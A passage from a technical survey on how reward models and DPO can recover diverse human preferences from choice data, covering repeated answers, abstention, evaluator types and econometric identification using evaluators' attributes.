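Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases. When users choose between two phrases, the opposite personalities cancel out, so the choices look as if 60% of users were indifferent. The table shows how accurately the trained models predicted each personality's preferences.

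| Training method | First personality | Second (its opposite) | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One ordinary DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

As the theory predicts, choices from three options helped most with the two opposite personalities. They did not help with the third, for which a single ordinary model was the most accurate of the methods that didn't know the true types. By another measure, the average gap in learned reward between preferred and rejected phrases, EM-DPO did better with choices from three options for all three personalities.

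The test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from identification. A choice from three options rules out two alternatives instead of one, so it gives more information even about people whose tastes nobody opposes. A comparison with a larger number of pairwise choices would help separate the effect of identification from that of the extra information. The scores also use whichever trained model suits each personality best, which can push accuracy above 50% by chance. The models with known types do much better, so a method can fall far short even when its data identify the types in principle.

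Choosing the number of types is also difficult. The researchers chose it by testing on extra data from each known group, and four types worked best even though there were only three personalities. A developer who doesn't know the groups wouldn't have this data.

When a new user's type is unknown, a chatbot still needs a single way to respond. Chidambaram and colleagues add a step that combines the separate models into one, to minimize the largest loss for any type. In the personality test, the largest loss was 3.44 with this method, compared with 4.14 for ordinary DPO and 6.26 for an equal mix of the separate models. These losses are calculated from the rewards and types that EM-DPO has learned, so the combined model doesn't protect a real minority that the algorithm misses.

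## Several answers from the same evaluator

Suppose half the evaluators choose a and half choose b. Three different populations could produce that vote. Everyone might waver between a and b from one moment to the next. Half might always prefer a and the other half always b. Or nobody might have a preference, and people answer only because the form requires it. A developer might average out the wavering in the first case, offer the two groups different answers in the second, and ask a better question in the third. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that single anonymous choices can't distinguish these cases, and identify which additional data can.

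### Noise, lasting disagreement and no preference

Count a preference for a as +1, a preference for b as −1 and no preference as 0. Let m be the average score an evaluator would give if asked the same question many times. Someone who always has a preference, and prefers a 90% of the time, has m = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Three quantities then describe the population:

- μ, the average of m across evaluators, measures overall support for a over b;
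- τ, the variance of m across evaluators, measures lasting disagreement;
- α is the average probability of having no preference.

If the form forces a choice, Saravanan and colleagues assume that evaluators with no preference toss a fair coin. Option a then gets a share (1 + μ)/2 of the choices, so the vote identifies μ. It only sets bounds on the other two. An evaluator who has no preference a fraction n of the time can't have an m above 1 − n or below −(1 − n). Since m² is never larger than the absolute value of m, it can't exceed 1 − n either. Averaging over evaluators gives

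α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Any values of α and τ within these limits fit the vote. After a 50–50 vote, they can be any non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1. The wavering population has α = τ = 0, the divided one has τ = 1, and the one without preferences has α = 1.

Asking each evaluator twice identifies τ, if the two answers are independent given that person's m. The product of one person's two scores then averages m², so

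τ = E[m²] − μ²,

which is the covariance between first and second answers. Saravanan and colleagues also express it through disagreement rates: τ is twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themself.

For example, suppose half the evaluators choose a with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Two randomly drawn evaluators disagree 50% of the time, while one evaluator who answers twice gives conflicting answers 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The gap is 0.32, and twice that is 0.64, the variance of m when half the population is at +0.8 and half at −0.8. In the wavering population, both rates would be 50% and τ would be zero.

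Repeated answers don't identify α. A population in which 32% always choose a, 32% always choose b, and 36% have no preference and toss a coin each time would give the same pairs of answers. Four answers per person would distinguish the two populations, because about 34% of people in this one would choose a all four times, compared with 33% in the other. But no number of forced answers can distinguish a coin toss by someone with no preference from a passing whim. An abstain button can, because the 36% with no preference would press it and nobody in the other population would.

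| Data from each evaluator | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forced choice | Identified | Bounded | Bounded |
| Two forced choices | Identified | Identified | Bounded |
| One choice with an abstain option | Identified | Bounded | Identified |
| Both kinds, from separate samples | Identified | Identified | Identified |

People with no preference may not choose as evenly as a fair coin. Suppose 40% of people have no preference and pick the first option on the screen 75% of the time, while everyone else splits evenly. The first option gets 60% of the vote even though it has no more support than the other. If the size of this bias is unknown, forced choices don't identify even μ. Showing the options in random order would solve this problem, but not a habit of picking the longer answer when in doubt.

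An abstain button also lumps together people who find the options equally good, people who can't compare them and people who refuse to answer. Separate buttons would identify the share of each group. Likewise, τ includes any lasting difference between people, such as different readings of the instructions, so a high τ doesn't prove that their values differ.

If μ is already known accurately, asking 400 people the same question twice is enough to estimate τ for that question with a standard error of at most 0.05. But a developer with 10,000 prompts would need 400 people to answer each prompt twice, or a model that uses results from some prompts to estimate τ for others.

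### How many repeats recover the average

Knowing τ still doesn't show which option has the higher average utility. The two mirror-image populations that set the earlier bounds for a tied vote at β = 5 have averages of +0.21 and −0.21, but both have μ = 0 and τ ≈ 0.70. Asking everyone twice therefore gives identical data for both. Asking three times distinguishes them, because 41% of people choose a every time in the first population and 36% in the second.

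Aiyer and Shao work out how many answers are necessary in general. If an evaluator chooses a with probability p, the probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Even with unlimited evaluators, d answers from each therefore determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d. The utility difference is (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial, so some ambiguity about its average always remains. This ambiguity shrinks exponentially with d, by roughly three quarters for each extra answer at β = 1 and by 15% at β = 5.

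Let Δ be the smallest gap in average utility between any two options. The number of repeats needed to rank the options correctly grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), and no method can improve on that rate. The result assumes that β is known and the same for everyone.

The obvious method does much worse. It estimates each person's L by maximum likelihood from their own answers, clips each estimate to the range from −1 to 1, and averages the results. If someone's true L is 1, their estimate falls below 1 when they happen to choose a less often than expected, but clipping keeps it at 1 when they choose a more often. The average estimate is therefore too low by an amount of order 1/√d, and getting this bias below Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² repeats.

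For example, suppose β = 1, 35% of evaluators have L = +1, and 65% have L = −0.5. The true average is then +0.025, but with four answers from each evaluator, the obvious method gives an average of about −0.009 and ranks the options in the wrong order. Recruiting more evaluators would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong ranking.

The remedy is a small change to the formula. If a person chooses a in w of d answers, the maximum likelihood estimate without any cut-off is (1/β) log(w/(d − w)), which is infinite when all the answers agree. Aiyer and Shao replace it with

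(1/β)(H_w − H_(d−w)), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

With β = 1, three choices of a out of four give 0.83 instead of 1.10, and four out of four give 2.08 instead of infinity. These harmonic numbers work because the log odds equal an infinite series,

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

and the average of H_w − H_(d−w) is exactly the sum of its first d terms. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows. In the example, the corrected estimates average +0.010, which is too small but has the right sign.

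The series also suggests a way to ask fewer questions. Since p^k is the probability of choosing a k times in a row, runs of identical answers estimate each term directly. Aiyer and Shao draw a random number K for each evaluator, ask the question K times, and divide the k-th term by the probability that K is at least k. Long interviews are rare but carry extra weight, and the expected number of answers per person stays constant however small Δ is.

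However, that constant depends heavily on β. In the version with no upper limit on K, the expected number of answers must exceed 1 + e^β, which is 3.7 at β = 1 but 149 at β = 5. Careful evaluators, who have a high β, rarely choose the option they value less, so it takes a very long run of answers to tell how strong their preference is.

Aiyer and Shao compared the methods at β = 1, in artificial populations and in one based on LM Arena. For the LM Arena population, they grouped prompts into 30 clusters, fitted scores for five language models in each cluster, and treated the clusters as contexts with different utilities. They rescaled the scores so that neighbouring models differed by 0.005 in average utility. They also made a harder mix of clusters, designed to make the obvious method fail without changing any average. The table shows the smallest number of answers per context, among the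 values they tried, that gave the right ranking with unlimited contexts.

| Population | Obvious method | Harmonic correction | Randomised method (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, actual mix of prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arena, hardest mix | 96 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Artificial, Δ = 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Artificial, Δ = 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 |

Single answers were enough with the actual mix of prompts, so the worst case does not always occur. But even when each person gives only a few repeat answers, recovering the ranking can still require a lot of data overall. In the hardest Arena mix, with 100,000 contexts and up to 32 answers in each, the harmonic correction recovered the full ranking in 60% of simulations and the randomised method in 9%, though the randomised method used far fewer questions. With a million contexts, these rates rose to 99.95% and 64%.

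The repeats themselves were simulated. LM Arena's real users averaged fewer than three votes each in its January 2024 dataset.

### Different questions to the same person

Most people would soon tire of answering the same question. If an evaluator's utility is a weighted sum of known features, answers to different questions also help. For each pair of options, the model gives

w · (x_a − x_b) = log(p/(1 − p)),

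where w contains the person's taste weights. Chidambaram and colleagues note that these equations have a unique solution for w if the matrix whose rows are the feature differences has full rank, meaning that it has as many independent rows as there are features.

Suppose chatbot responses differ only in length and formality. A person has log odds of 1 in favour of a response that is one unit longer, and 0.5 in favour of one that is one unit longer and one unit more formal. The person's weights must be 1 for length and −0.5 for formality. If the responses in the second comparison had differed only by two units of length, it would have added no information about formality, however often the person answered.

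This calculation assumes each choice probability is known. With only one answer per pair, an analyst would have to fit a logistic regression, which requires many more pairs than features. A reward model built on a language model can have thousands of features, so Chidambaram and colleagues consider the approach impractical for realistic reward models.

Each evaluator may need to compare fewer pairs if people's weights share a structure. Suppose there are 1,000 features, but everyone's weights are combinations of the same three patterns. Then w_i = Bc_i, where the 1,000 × 3 matrix B is the same for everyone and c_i contains three numbers for evaluator i. If the analyst knows B and the choice probabilities, three suitably different pairs are enough to identify c_i.

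Two linked answers from each of many people can identify the shared patterns. For two options whose features differ by a small amount d, an evaluator's m is approximately w · d/2. If the same person also compares options that differ by d′, the product of their two scores averages about dᵀE[wwᵀ]d′/4 across the population. Varying the two questions identifies the matrix E[wwᵀ], whose columns span the same three dimensions as B if people vary in all three. With only one answer per person, such questions identify only the average of w.

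Evaluators may also share structure by falling into a small number of types. In the earlier example of EM-DPO, after one answer the probability that an evaluator belonged to a particular type was two thirds. After five such answers it would be 97%. Chidambaram and colleagues also tested the method on simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 questions according to their country's polling data. Without knowing the countries, it predicted preferences with 71% to 77% accuracy, about the same as separate models trained with the countries known (70% to 78%). But a single ordinary DPO model reached 68% to 75%, so there was little disagreement for the method to recover.

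It is less clear how well a few answers predict a new person's other choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a language model to predict a person's next choice from several earlier ones, without retraining. They used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, and held some participants out of training. For the held-out participants, accuracy was 58.1% after four choices, 62.5% after eight and 63.1% after 16. Adding response times raised accuracy after 16 choices to 70.5%.

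Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new person from choices alone is impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified model. The model averages the person's choices, each multiplied by the feature difference, and then applies one fixed matrix to the result. That average is a curved function of the person's weights w, which no fixed matrix can undo for everyone. But if the feature differences have full rank, different weights always give different averages, so a more flexible method could recover w from the same average.

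### A correction to DPO from paired labels

Shirali and colleagues use two labels from each person to improve a single model for everyone. Standard DPO treats the win rate as σ(E[L]), as if everyone had the average utility difference. A better approximation adds a term for the variance of L:

E[σ(L)] ≈ σ(E[L]) + ½σ″(E[L]) Var(L).

To estimate the variance, they train a model J on pairs of labels by the same person, usually about different prompts. J predicts the probability that someone gives two particular answers. The researchers then enter the same question twice, although nobody needs to have answered it twice. Let J₁ be the predicted probability of choosing a both times, and J₂ that of choosing a and then b. The variance estimate is

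(J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(E[L])².

Since J₁ + J₂ is the probability of choosing a in a single answer, the numerator is the variance of people's choice probabilities. It equals τ/4 when the answers are independent given each person's values. Dividing by the denominator approximately converts this variance into a variance of utilities.

The correction can't always fix the ranking, because the variance measures how much people disagree but not which side feels more strongly. Standard DPO gives the same estimate, +0.17, for populations one and two in the earlier table of equal win rates. The correction raises the estimate to about +0.32 for population one, closer to the true +0.60, but it also raises the estimate to about +0.28 for population two, further from the true −0.10.

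With more than two options, the correction can change which one ranks first. Shirali and colleagues simulated three user types with 40 possible responses per prompt. Standard DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average utility. The corrected version came closer to the best policy when they made the correction stronger than the theory recommends.

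### Labels from every type

Suppose the developer knows the types, they are equally common, and one member of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that the unanimous verdicts are enough to recover average utility. With β = 1, the probability that every type picks a is the product of σ(L_u) over the types u, and the probability that every type picks b is the product of σ(−L_u). Since σ(L_u)/σ(−L_u) = e^(L_u), the odds of a unanimous a against a unanimous b are e raised to the sum of the L_u. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of types gives the average L_u exactly.

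In the earlier example about summaries, medium length narrowly beats long despite its lower average utility. The utility of medium minus that of long is −3, +1 and +1 for the three types, which sums to −1. Medium therefore wins only 26.9% of the unanimous verdicts, which is log odds of −1. Dividing the log odds by three gives the correct average difference of −1/3.

But the types agree on only 9.4% of these comparisons, and the method discards the rest. Ten types who are all indifferent would agree 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the language model directly on such labels and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. The developer can avoid this restriction by first training a separate reward model for each type and then averaging the scores. This uses all the labels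 but requires more training and storage.

They also tried the unanimous-verdict method on a language model, using real chatbot responses and three simulated types of evaluator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the DPO model's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But to get a verdict on every pair, the researchers resampled the three types' answers until all three agreed, which would have required extra labels from real evaluators.

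### Are repeated answers independent?

The results on repeats and paired labels assume that people's values stay the same and that, given those values, one answer doesn't affect another. Memory violates the second assumption and makes the estimate of τ too high. Suppose everyone wavers, with no lasting preference, but 40% of people remember their first answer and repeat it. The same person then gives conflicting answers 30% of the time, compared with 50% for two different people, and the formula gives τ = 0.40 when the true value is zero. Changes of mind violate the first assumption and make the estimate too low. If people are firmly divided but 20% switch sides between the two sessions, the formula gives 0.60, although τ is 1 at any given moment.

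There is little evidence on how stable an evaluator's answers are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared chatbot responses and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgements of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better". That makes the test labels more reliable but leaves out people with weak preferences.

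People answer more consistently on some other tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and repeated some pairs after a delay with the order reversed. No rating changed by more than one point. This result may not carry over to preferences, and on a five-point preference scale even a one-point change can turn "slightly better" into "about the same".

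An evaluator's inconsistent answers can also share a cause rather than being independent errors. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the text in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The labels followed nearly the same sequence, shifted by one step, so a single change of interpretation altered many answers together. The study had only one reader, and the task was not about preferences. If evaluators of chatbots behave similarly, two labels from one session will share that session's interpretation, and the paired-label method will count that interpretation as lasting disagreement.

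A third answer allows a partial test of whether a person's answers are independent given stable values. If they are, the orders aab, aba and baa should be equally common among people who choose a twice and b once. If people tend to repeat their latest answer, or gradually change their minds, aba will be rarer. The test can't detect people who pick at random the first time and stick to that choice, because their answers look exactly like those of people with a firm preference.

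Longer delays between repeated questions make it harder to remember an earlier answer but leave more time for values to change. Asking different questions prevents people from repeating themselves, but the analyst then has to rely on a model of how the questions are related. It would also help to spread each person's questions over several days and check whether answers from the same day agree more closely than answers from different days.

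## Using observed attributes of evaluators to recover their values

More people will give their age, job or postcode than will answer the same question four times. With unlimited data, an analyst who records these attributes alongside one choice per person can learn how often each group chooses each option, but not what the people in a group value, because any group can itself contain people with different values.

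The two populations described earlier both choose option a 54.2% of the time, but a minority strongly prefers a in the first and a minority strongly prefers b in the second. If doctors resemble the first population and patients resemble the second, a table of choices by occupation shows no difference between them, even though doctors prefer a by 0.60 units on average and patients prefer b by 0.10.

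Splitting the data by an attribute also does little to narrow the range of possible averages. With β = 5 and L between −1 and 1, a tied vote is consistent with any average from −0.21 to +0.21. Suppose an attribute divides evaluators into two equal groups, and the first group chooses a 95% of the time while the second group chooses it 5% of the time. The same calculation within each group puts the first group's average between 0.59 and 0.93, and the second's between −0.93 and −0.59. The overall average can still be anywhere from −0.17 to +0.17, even though the attribute predicts almost every choice. The split does prove that people disagree, since the groups' average scores are +0.9 and −0.9, and so τ, the measure of lasting disagreement, is at least 0.81.

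To learn more, the analyst needs an assumption about how the attribute relates to people's values.

### Attributes with a known effect

Suppose a town offers everyone a place at a new clinic, and people accept if the time they are willing to travel exceeds their travel time to it. Of those who live 10 minutes away, 70% accept. At 20 minutes 50% accept, and at 40 minutes 20% do. If willingness to travel is unrelated to where people live, these shares apply to the whole town, so 30% of residents would travel at most 10 minutes, 20% between 10 and 20, 30% between 20 and 40, and 20% longer. With residents at every distance, the acceptance rates would reveal the entire distribution of willingness, even though each person made only one choice.

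Economists call distance a special regressor in this setting. Each extra minute reduces the clinic's advantage by one minute for everyone, so the analyst sees how choices respond to a shift of known size. A shift like this would also distinguish the doctors from the patients. If option a became 2 units worse for everyone, doctors would choose it 32% of the time and patients 20% (with β = 1, as before).

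The method can also work when people make mistakes. Suppose people misjudge the clinic's advantage by a random number of minutes that averages zero and is unrelated to distance. The acceptance rates then give the distribution of willingness plus error, which is more spread out than the distribution of willingness but has the same average. If distances vary widely enough, single choices identify average willingness even when the analyst knows neither the evaluators' precision nor the shape of their errors. This is consistent with Shirali and colleagues' impossibility result, which applies to data with no information about evaluators. But the average is in minutes, and a minute may matter more to a parent with two jobs than to someone who is retired.

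*Semiparametric Qualitative Response Model Estimation with Unknown Heteroskedasticity or Instrumental Variables* (Lewbel, 1999) shows how to estimate such models with a method close to ordinary linear regression. The method gives more weight to acceptances at distances where few people live, so that no part of the range is underrepresented. A regression on age then shows how average willingness changes with age. The distribution of willingness can have any shape, and that shape can differ between age groups.

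Problems arise if nobody lives more than 40 minutes away. The most willing 20% might then be prepared to travel for 41 minutes or for four hours, and the data place no upper limit on the mean. Magnac and Maurin (2008), in *Partial Identification in Monotone Binary Models*, derive bounds for analysts who are prepared to assume a limit. Suppose that everyone would accept a clinic next door and nobody would travel for more than 120 minutes. If the data cover only the three distances, the mean is lowest when everyone is at the bottom of their range and highest when everyone is at the top:

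- lowest: 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 minutes;
- highest: 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 120 = 43 minutes.

The regression method, with Magnac and Maurin's weights for data of this kind, gives 29.5 minutes. This is the midpoint of the range from 16 to 43 minutes, and the data give no reason to prefer it to any other value in that range.

With residents at every distance up to 40 minutes, only the values of the top 20% remain uncertain. If acceptance starts at 100% next door and falls in a straight line from each known share to the next, the mean is between 21.5 and 37.5 minutes. As Magnac and Maurin acknowledge, the data can't test the assumed limit of 120 minutes, because nobody lives that far away.

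Some quantities don't depend on the top 20%. The median willingness is 20 minutes, whatever the limit. The analyst can also calculate what people 40 minutes away would gain if the clinic moved to within 10 minutes of them. Those willing to travel for 40 minutes would gain 30 minutes, those willing to travel for 25 would gain 15, and those unwilling to travel for 10 would gain nothing. The average gain is the area under the acceptance curve between 10 and 40 minutes, which is 13 minutes. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) similarly concludes that, for attitudes to risk, limited variation in the data identifies the shape of the distribution within an interval, but identifying the whole distribution takes much wider variation.

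Surveys often record a variable like distance only in bands, such as 20 to 40 minutes. Magnac and Maurin prove that, with such data, the effects of other attributes on willingness are exactly identified only if distances are evenly spread within each band.

The method fails if people settle near clinics they value. Suppose half the town would travel up to 50 minutes and lives 10 minutes away, while the other half would travel only up to 5 minutes and lives 40 minutes away. Everyone at 10 minutes accepts and nobody at 40 minutes does. An analyst would conclude that everyone's limit is between 10 and 40 minutes, when nobody's is. Recording age and health would help if distance were unrelated to willingness to travel among people of the same age and health.

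Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the threshold themselves. *Estimating features of a distribution from binomial data* (Lewbel, McFadden and Linton, 2011) applies this approach to surveys about public goods, such as protecting endangered species. The survey asks whether a person would pay a certain amount, and the researchers decide who sees which amount. Respondents can't choose their threshold the way they can choose where to live, but they also don't have to pay the amount they agree to.

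An older approach, which Manski began in 1975, makes a weaker assumption about people's unobserved tastes but recovers less. It assumes only that the median of these tastes does not depend on a person's attributes. Most people in a group then accept exactly when the group's median willingness exceeds the distance. Magnac and Maurin say, roughly, that Manski requires one quantile of the unobserved tastes to be unrelated to all the attributes, whereas Lewbel requires the whole distribution of tastes to be unrelated to one attribute.

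Suppose acceptance at 10, 20 and 40 minutes is 80%, 60% and 30% among older residents, and 60%, 40% and 10% among younger ones. The older group's median is then between 20 and 40 minutes and the younger group's is between 10 and 20, so the difference between the medians could be anything from 0 to 30 minutes. Data from more residents at the same three distances would not narrow this range, but data at distances in between would.

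Attributes that take only a few values also cause trouble for estimation. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2026) shows that Manski's maximum score estimator, which picks the weights that agree with the most choices, can converge to one of several regions at random. In the town as a whole, for example, exactly half the people at 20 minutes accept, so slightly more or slightly fewer than half will accept in almost any sample. The estimated median is therefore sometimes between 10 and 20 minutes and sometimes between 20 and 40, however large the sample.

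Distance and price are unusual because we know how much each extra unit lowers an option's utility. We don't know in advance, for example, how much an extra year of an evaluator's age adds to the utility of one chatbot response over another.

### Attributes that change the mix of types

Some attributes may indicate who is likely to hold which values without affecting the values themselves. Henry, Kitamura and Salanié (2014), in *Partial identification of finite mixtures in econometric models*, work out what such an attribute reveals. Suppose the same two evaluator types live in the north and south of a country, in different proportions, and people of the same type choose alike wherever they live. If λ(z) is the second type's share of region z, and P₁ and P₂ are the two types' choice frequencies, then

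P(a | z) = (1 − λ(z)) P₁(a) + λ(z) P₂(a),

and likewise for every other option. Each region's choice frequencies are therefore a weighted average of the two types' frequencies, so they lie on the straight line between them. The first two rows of this table are invented data, and the other two show what the data imply about the types.

| | Choose a | Choose b | Choose c |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60% | 25% | 15% |
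| South | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| First type | 60–80% | 20–25% | 0–15% |
| Second type | 0–20% | 35–40% | 45–60% |

Moving from north to south changes the three frequencies by −40, +10 and +30 percentage points. The first type's frequencies must lie on the line through the northern and southern frequencies, either at the northern end or beyond it. Extending the line past the northern end by half the distance between the two regions gives 80%, 20% and 0%, and going further would make the frequency of c negative. By the same reasoning, the second type's frequencies lie between the southern frequencies and 0%, 40% and 60%, inclusive.

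Two numbers remain unknown, namely how far each type lies beyond its region. The second type could make up from none to a third of the north, and from two thirds to all of the south. For J types, Henry and colleagues show that J(J − 1) numbers remain unknown, or 6 for three types and 12 for four. The data do identify the ratios between the types' differences in choice frequency. For every 4 points by which the first type's frequency of choosing a exceeds the second's, its frequency of choosing c is 3 points lower than the second's and its frequency of choosing b is 1 point lower.

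More extreme regions narrow the ranges. If people in the west chose a 72% of the time, b 22% and c 6%, the first type would have to choose a at least 72% of the time. The ranges shrink to single values if the first type never chooses c and the second never chooses a. The types' frequencies are then at the far ends of their ranges, and the second type makes up 25% of the north and 75% of the south. But logit evaluators have some chance of choosing each option, so this condition can't hold for them. For outcomes such as amounts of money, *Inference On Two-Component Mixtures Under Tail Restrictions* (Jochmans, Henry and Salanie) gets exact answers by adding assumptions about which type dominates among the lowest and highest values.

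In each region, the ranges also allow either a or c to have the higher average utility. If each type follows a logit model with β = 1, the first type values a at least log(60/15), or 1.4 units, above c. This difference has no upper limit, because the first type might almost never choose c. The second type values c at least 0.8 units above a, again with no upper limit, so either type's preference could outweigh the other's in the average.

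Pairwise choices narrow the possible populations further if each type follows the Bradley–Terry model. With three options, there are three win rates, and for any single type the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. Applying this rule to points on the line through the two regions' win rates gives a cubic equation, which usually has at most three solutions. The types must be two of these solutions, one on each side of the observed regions, so at most two populations fit. With four options, each set of three has its own cubic equation, and generically only the true types solve them all, so the two regions' win rates identify both types. Without any attribute, identifying two types from pairs takes at least five options.

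This all assumes that people of the same type have the same values in every region. With only two regions, two types can fit any data, because everyone in the north could belong to one type and everyone in the south to the other. A third region allows a test. If people in the midlands chose a, b and c 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, these frequencies would not lie on the line. That would mean there are more than two types, or that people of the same type value the options differently in different regions, but the data wouldn't show which. Henry and colleagues give a procedure for finding the smallest number of types that fits the data. They also suggest combining attributes with repeated answers, since three linked answers per person can identify the types under certain conditions.

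### Attributes that affect how people value features

Many attributes do change what people value. Income affects how much people mind a high price, and family size affects how much they value a spacious car. *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data* (Berry and Haile, 2024) studies what analysts can learn from records that link each consumer's attributes to their choices across many markets. The main difficulty is that analysts don't observe all of a product's qualities. Sellers charge more for better products, so expensive products can sell well even if everyone would rather pay less.

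Their argument relies on a product's hidden quality being the same for everyone in a market, while people's attributes vary. Suppose each city has one private clinic, and older people like it more than younger people do.

1. Find two cities where the clinics have the same price and the same recorded features. In the first, half of 40-year-olds choose the clinic. In the second, half of 50-year-olds do.
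2. The choice rates match, so the second clinic's hidden quality must be lower by an amount that ten years of age, from 40 to 50, exactly offsets.
3. Suppose the choice rate rises by 2 percentage points per year of age around 40 in the first city, and by 1 point per year around 50 in the second. An extra year then matters twice as much at 40 as at 50.
4. Linking many such comparisons gives the whole effect of age, up to an arbitrary scale, and places each clinic's hidden quality on the same scale.
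5. To find the effect of price, compare cities where prices differ for reasons unrelated to hidden quality, such as local rents.

The second step assumes that hidden quality and some transformation of age affect choices only through their sum, and that different sums lead to different choice rates. With several products, Berry and Haile generally need at least as many continuously varying attributes as products, although under stronger assumptions a single yes-or-no attribute can be enough.

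Unlike the special regressor, the attributes don't need a known effect or a very wide range, and none has to affect only one option. In Berry and Haile's example of a two-party election, age, income and education may all influence how people vote, but none affects the appeal of just one party. With individual records, the analyst also needs only half as many outside sources of variation, such as local rents, as with data on total sales alone. *Uniformly Consistent Semi-nonparametric Demand Estimation with Micro-Data* (2026) develops an estimator from this result by adding a more manageable formula for how attributes and prices translate into choices.

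The result identifies demand, such as the share of 40-year-olds who would choose the clinic at a different price, but it doesn't directly show how 40-year-olds differ from one another. Price can, however, play the role that distance did in the first clinic example. Capéau, De Sadeleer and Maes (2025), in *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice*, show that choice rates at different prices identify how welfare varies across people, whatever form their tastes take. A person's welfare here is the amount of money that would leave them equally well off at a fixed set of reference prices.

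The researcher has to choose the reference prices, and different prices can reverse which of two people is judged better off. One observed choice per person also doesn't identify whether the people who gain from a price cut were already well off. Capéau and colleagues need each person's choices before and after the price cut to identify this, and can otherwise give only bounds.

To study how tastes vary, analysts can also use an attribute that differs across options, such as each person's distance from each of two clinics. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* allows the dislike of travel to vary from person to person and from clinic to clinic. It doesn't assume a logit or any other formula for the rest of utility.

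The proof uses a symmetry that follows from people choosing what they like best. If everyone disliked an extra minute of travel to either clinic equally, adding a minute to the first trip would raise the second clinic's share by as much as adding a minute to the second trip would raise the first's. If the effects are instead 0.6 and 0.3 percentage points, people must, on average, dislike an extra minute to the first clinic twice as much. How these effects change as the trips get longer shows how much each dislike varies across people and whether the two are correlated.

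The comparison must be made near zero distance, so some people must live next to both clinics. People who dislike travel must also be no more attached to either clinic than anyone else. Even then, the data identify the averages of the dislikes only relative to one another, and likewise the averages of their squares and of each higher power. To recover their absolute sizes, the analyst must know the distribution of one dislike, or know its average and assume that it is independent of the other.

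### Reward models that take attributes as input

Reward models can also use attributes. In the simplest design, the model takes the evaluator's attributes z as input along with the prompt x and response y, and outputs a score r(x, y, z). With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, this is equivalent to fitting a separate reward model for each combination of attributes. The scores equal people's utilities only if everyone with the same attributes has the same utilities and the same precision.

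When people within a group disagree, a reward model's scores can differ between groups that have the same average utility. Suppose everyone in one group values option a 1 unit above option b. In another group, half value option a 4 units above option b and half value it 2 units below, so the average is also 1. With β = 1, the first group chooses option a 73% of the time and the second 55%. The reward model scores option a above option b by 1.0 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so the second group appears to prefer option a much less strongly.

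A more structured design lets attributes change the weights on a response's features. Liu and colleagues describe a common reward model whose score is η · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response, and η contains the weights. Letting each attribute add its own adjustment to η gives

r(x, y, z) = (η₀ + Az) · φ(x, y).

For LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, φ has 4,096 entries, so ten attributes would require 45,056 weights. Comparisons can identify the weights only if the features and attributes vary enough in combination.

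A linear model can predict weights for combinations of attributes that never appear in the data. Suppose the evaluators include young doctors, old doctors and young patients, but no old patients. The model calculates the old patients' weights by adding those of old doctors and young patients and subtracting those of young doctors. No comparison in the data can test this prediction, which depends entirely on the assumption that age changes the weights of doctors and patients by the same amount.

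Developers could also train a separate reward model for each of a few hidden types of evaluator and let attributes determine only how common each type is. This design allows evaluators in the same group to disagree, but it relies on the same assumption as the example of north and south.

| How attributes enter | Main identifying assumption | Possible error if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| As extra inputs | People with the same attributes have the same utilities and precision | A divided group appears to care less |
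| As linear changes to feature weights | The same, plus linear effects | Wrong scores for unseen combinations of attributes |
| As changes in type shares | Attributes don't affect what a type values, and each type follows Bradley–Terry | Differences in values look like differences in shares |

None of these designs includes a shift of known size, like distance in the clinic example. A developer could create one by offering users one response immediately or another after a randomly chosen delay. For any group whose attributes the developer records, the share who wait at each delay would show how many seconds of waiting the second response is worth to different people. This would work only with people who need the response themselves and can judge both responses before choosing, for instance from short previews. Paid evaluators have no use for the response, so their choices would mainly reflect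 how they value their time.

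## Selection, missing attributes and how much attributes explain

Recorded attributes are useful only if different groups answer comparable questions and the people who take part resemble those who don't. The clinic example and the random-coefficients logit both relied on similar assumptions. Chatbot feedback often violates them, because users write their own prompts and decide whether to take part.

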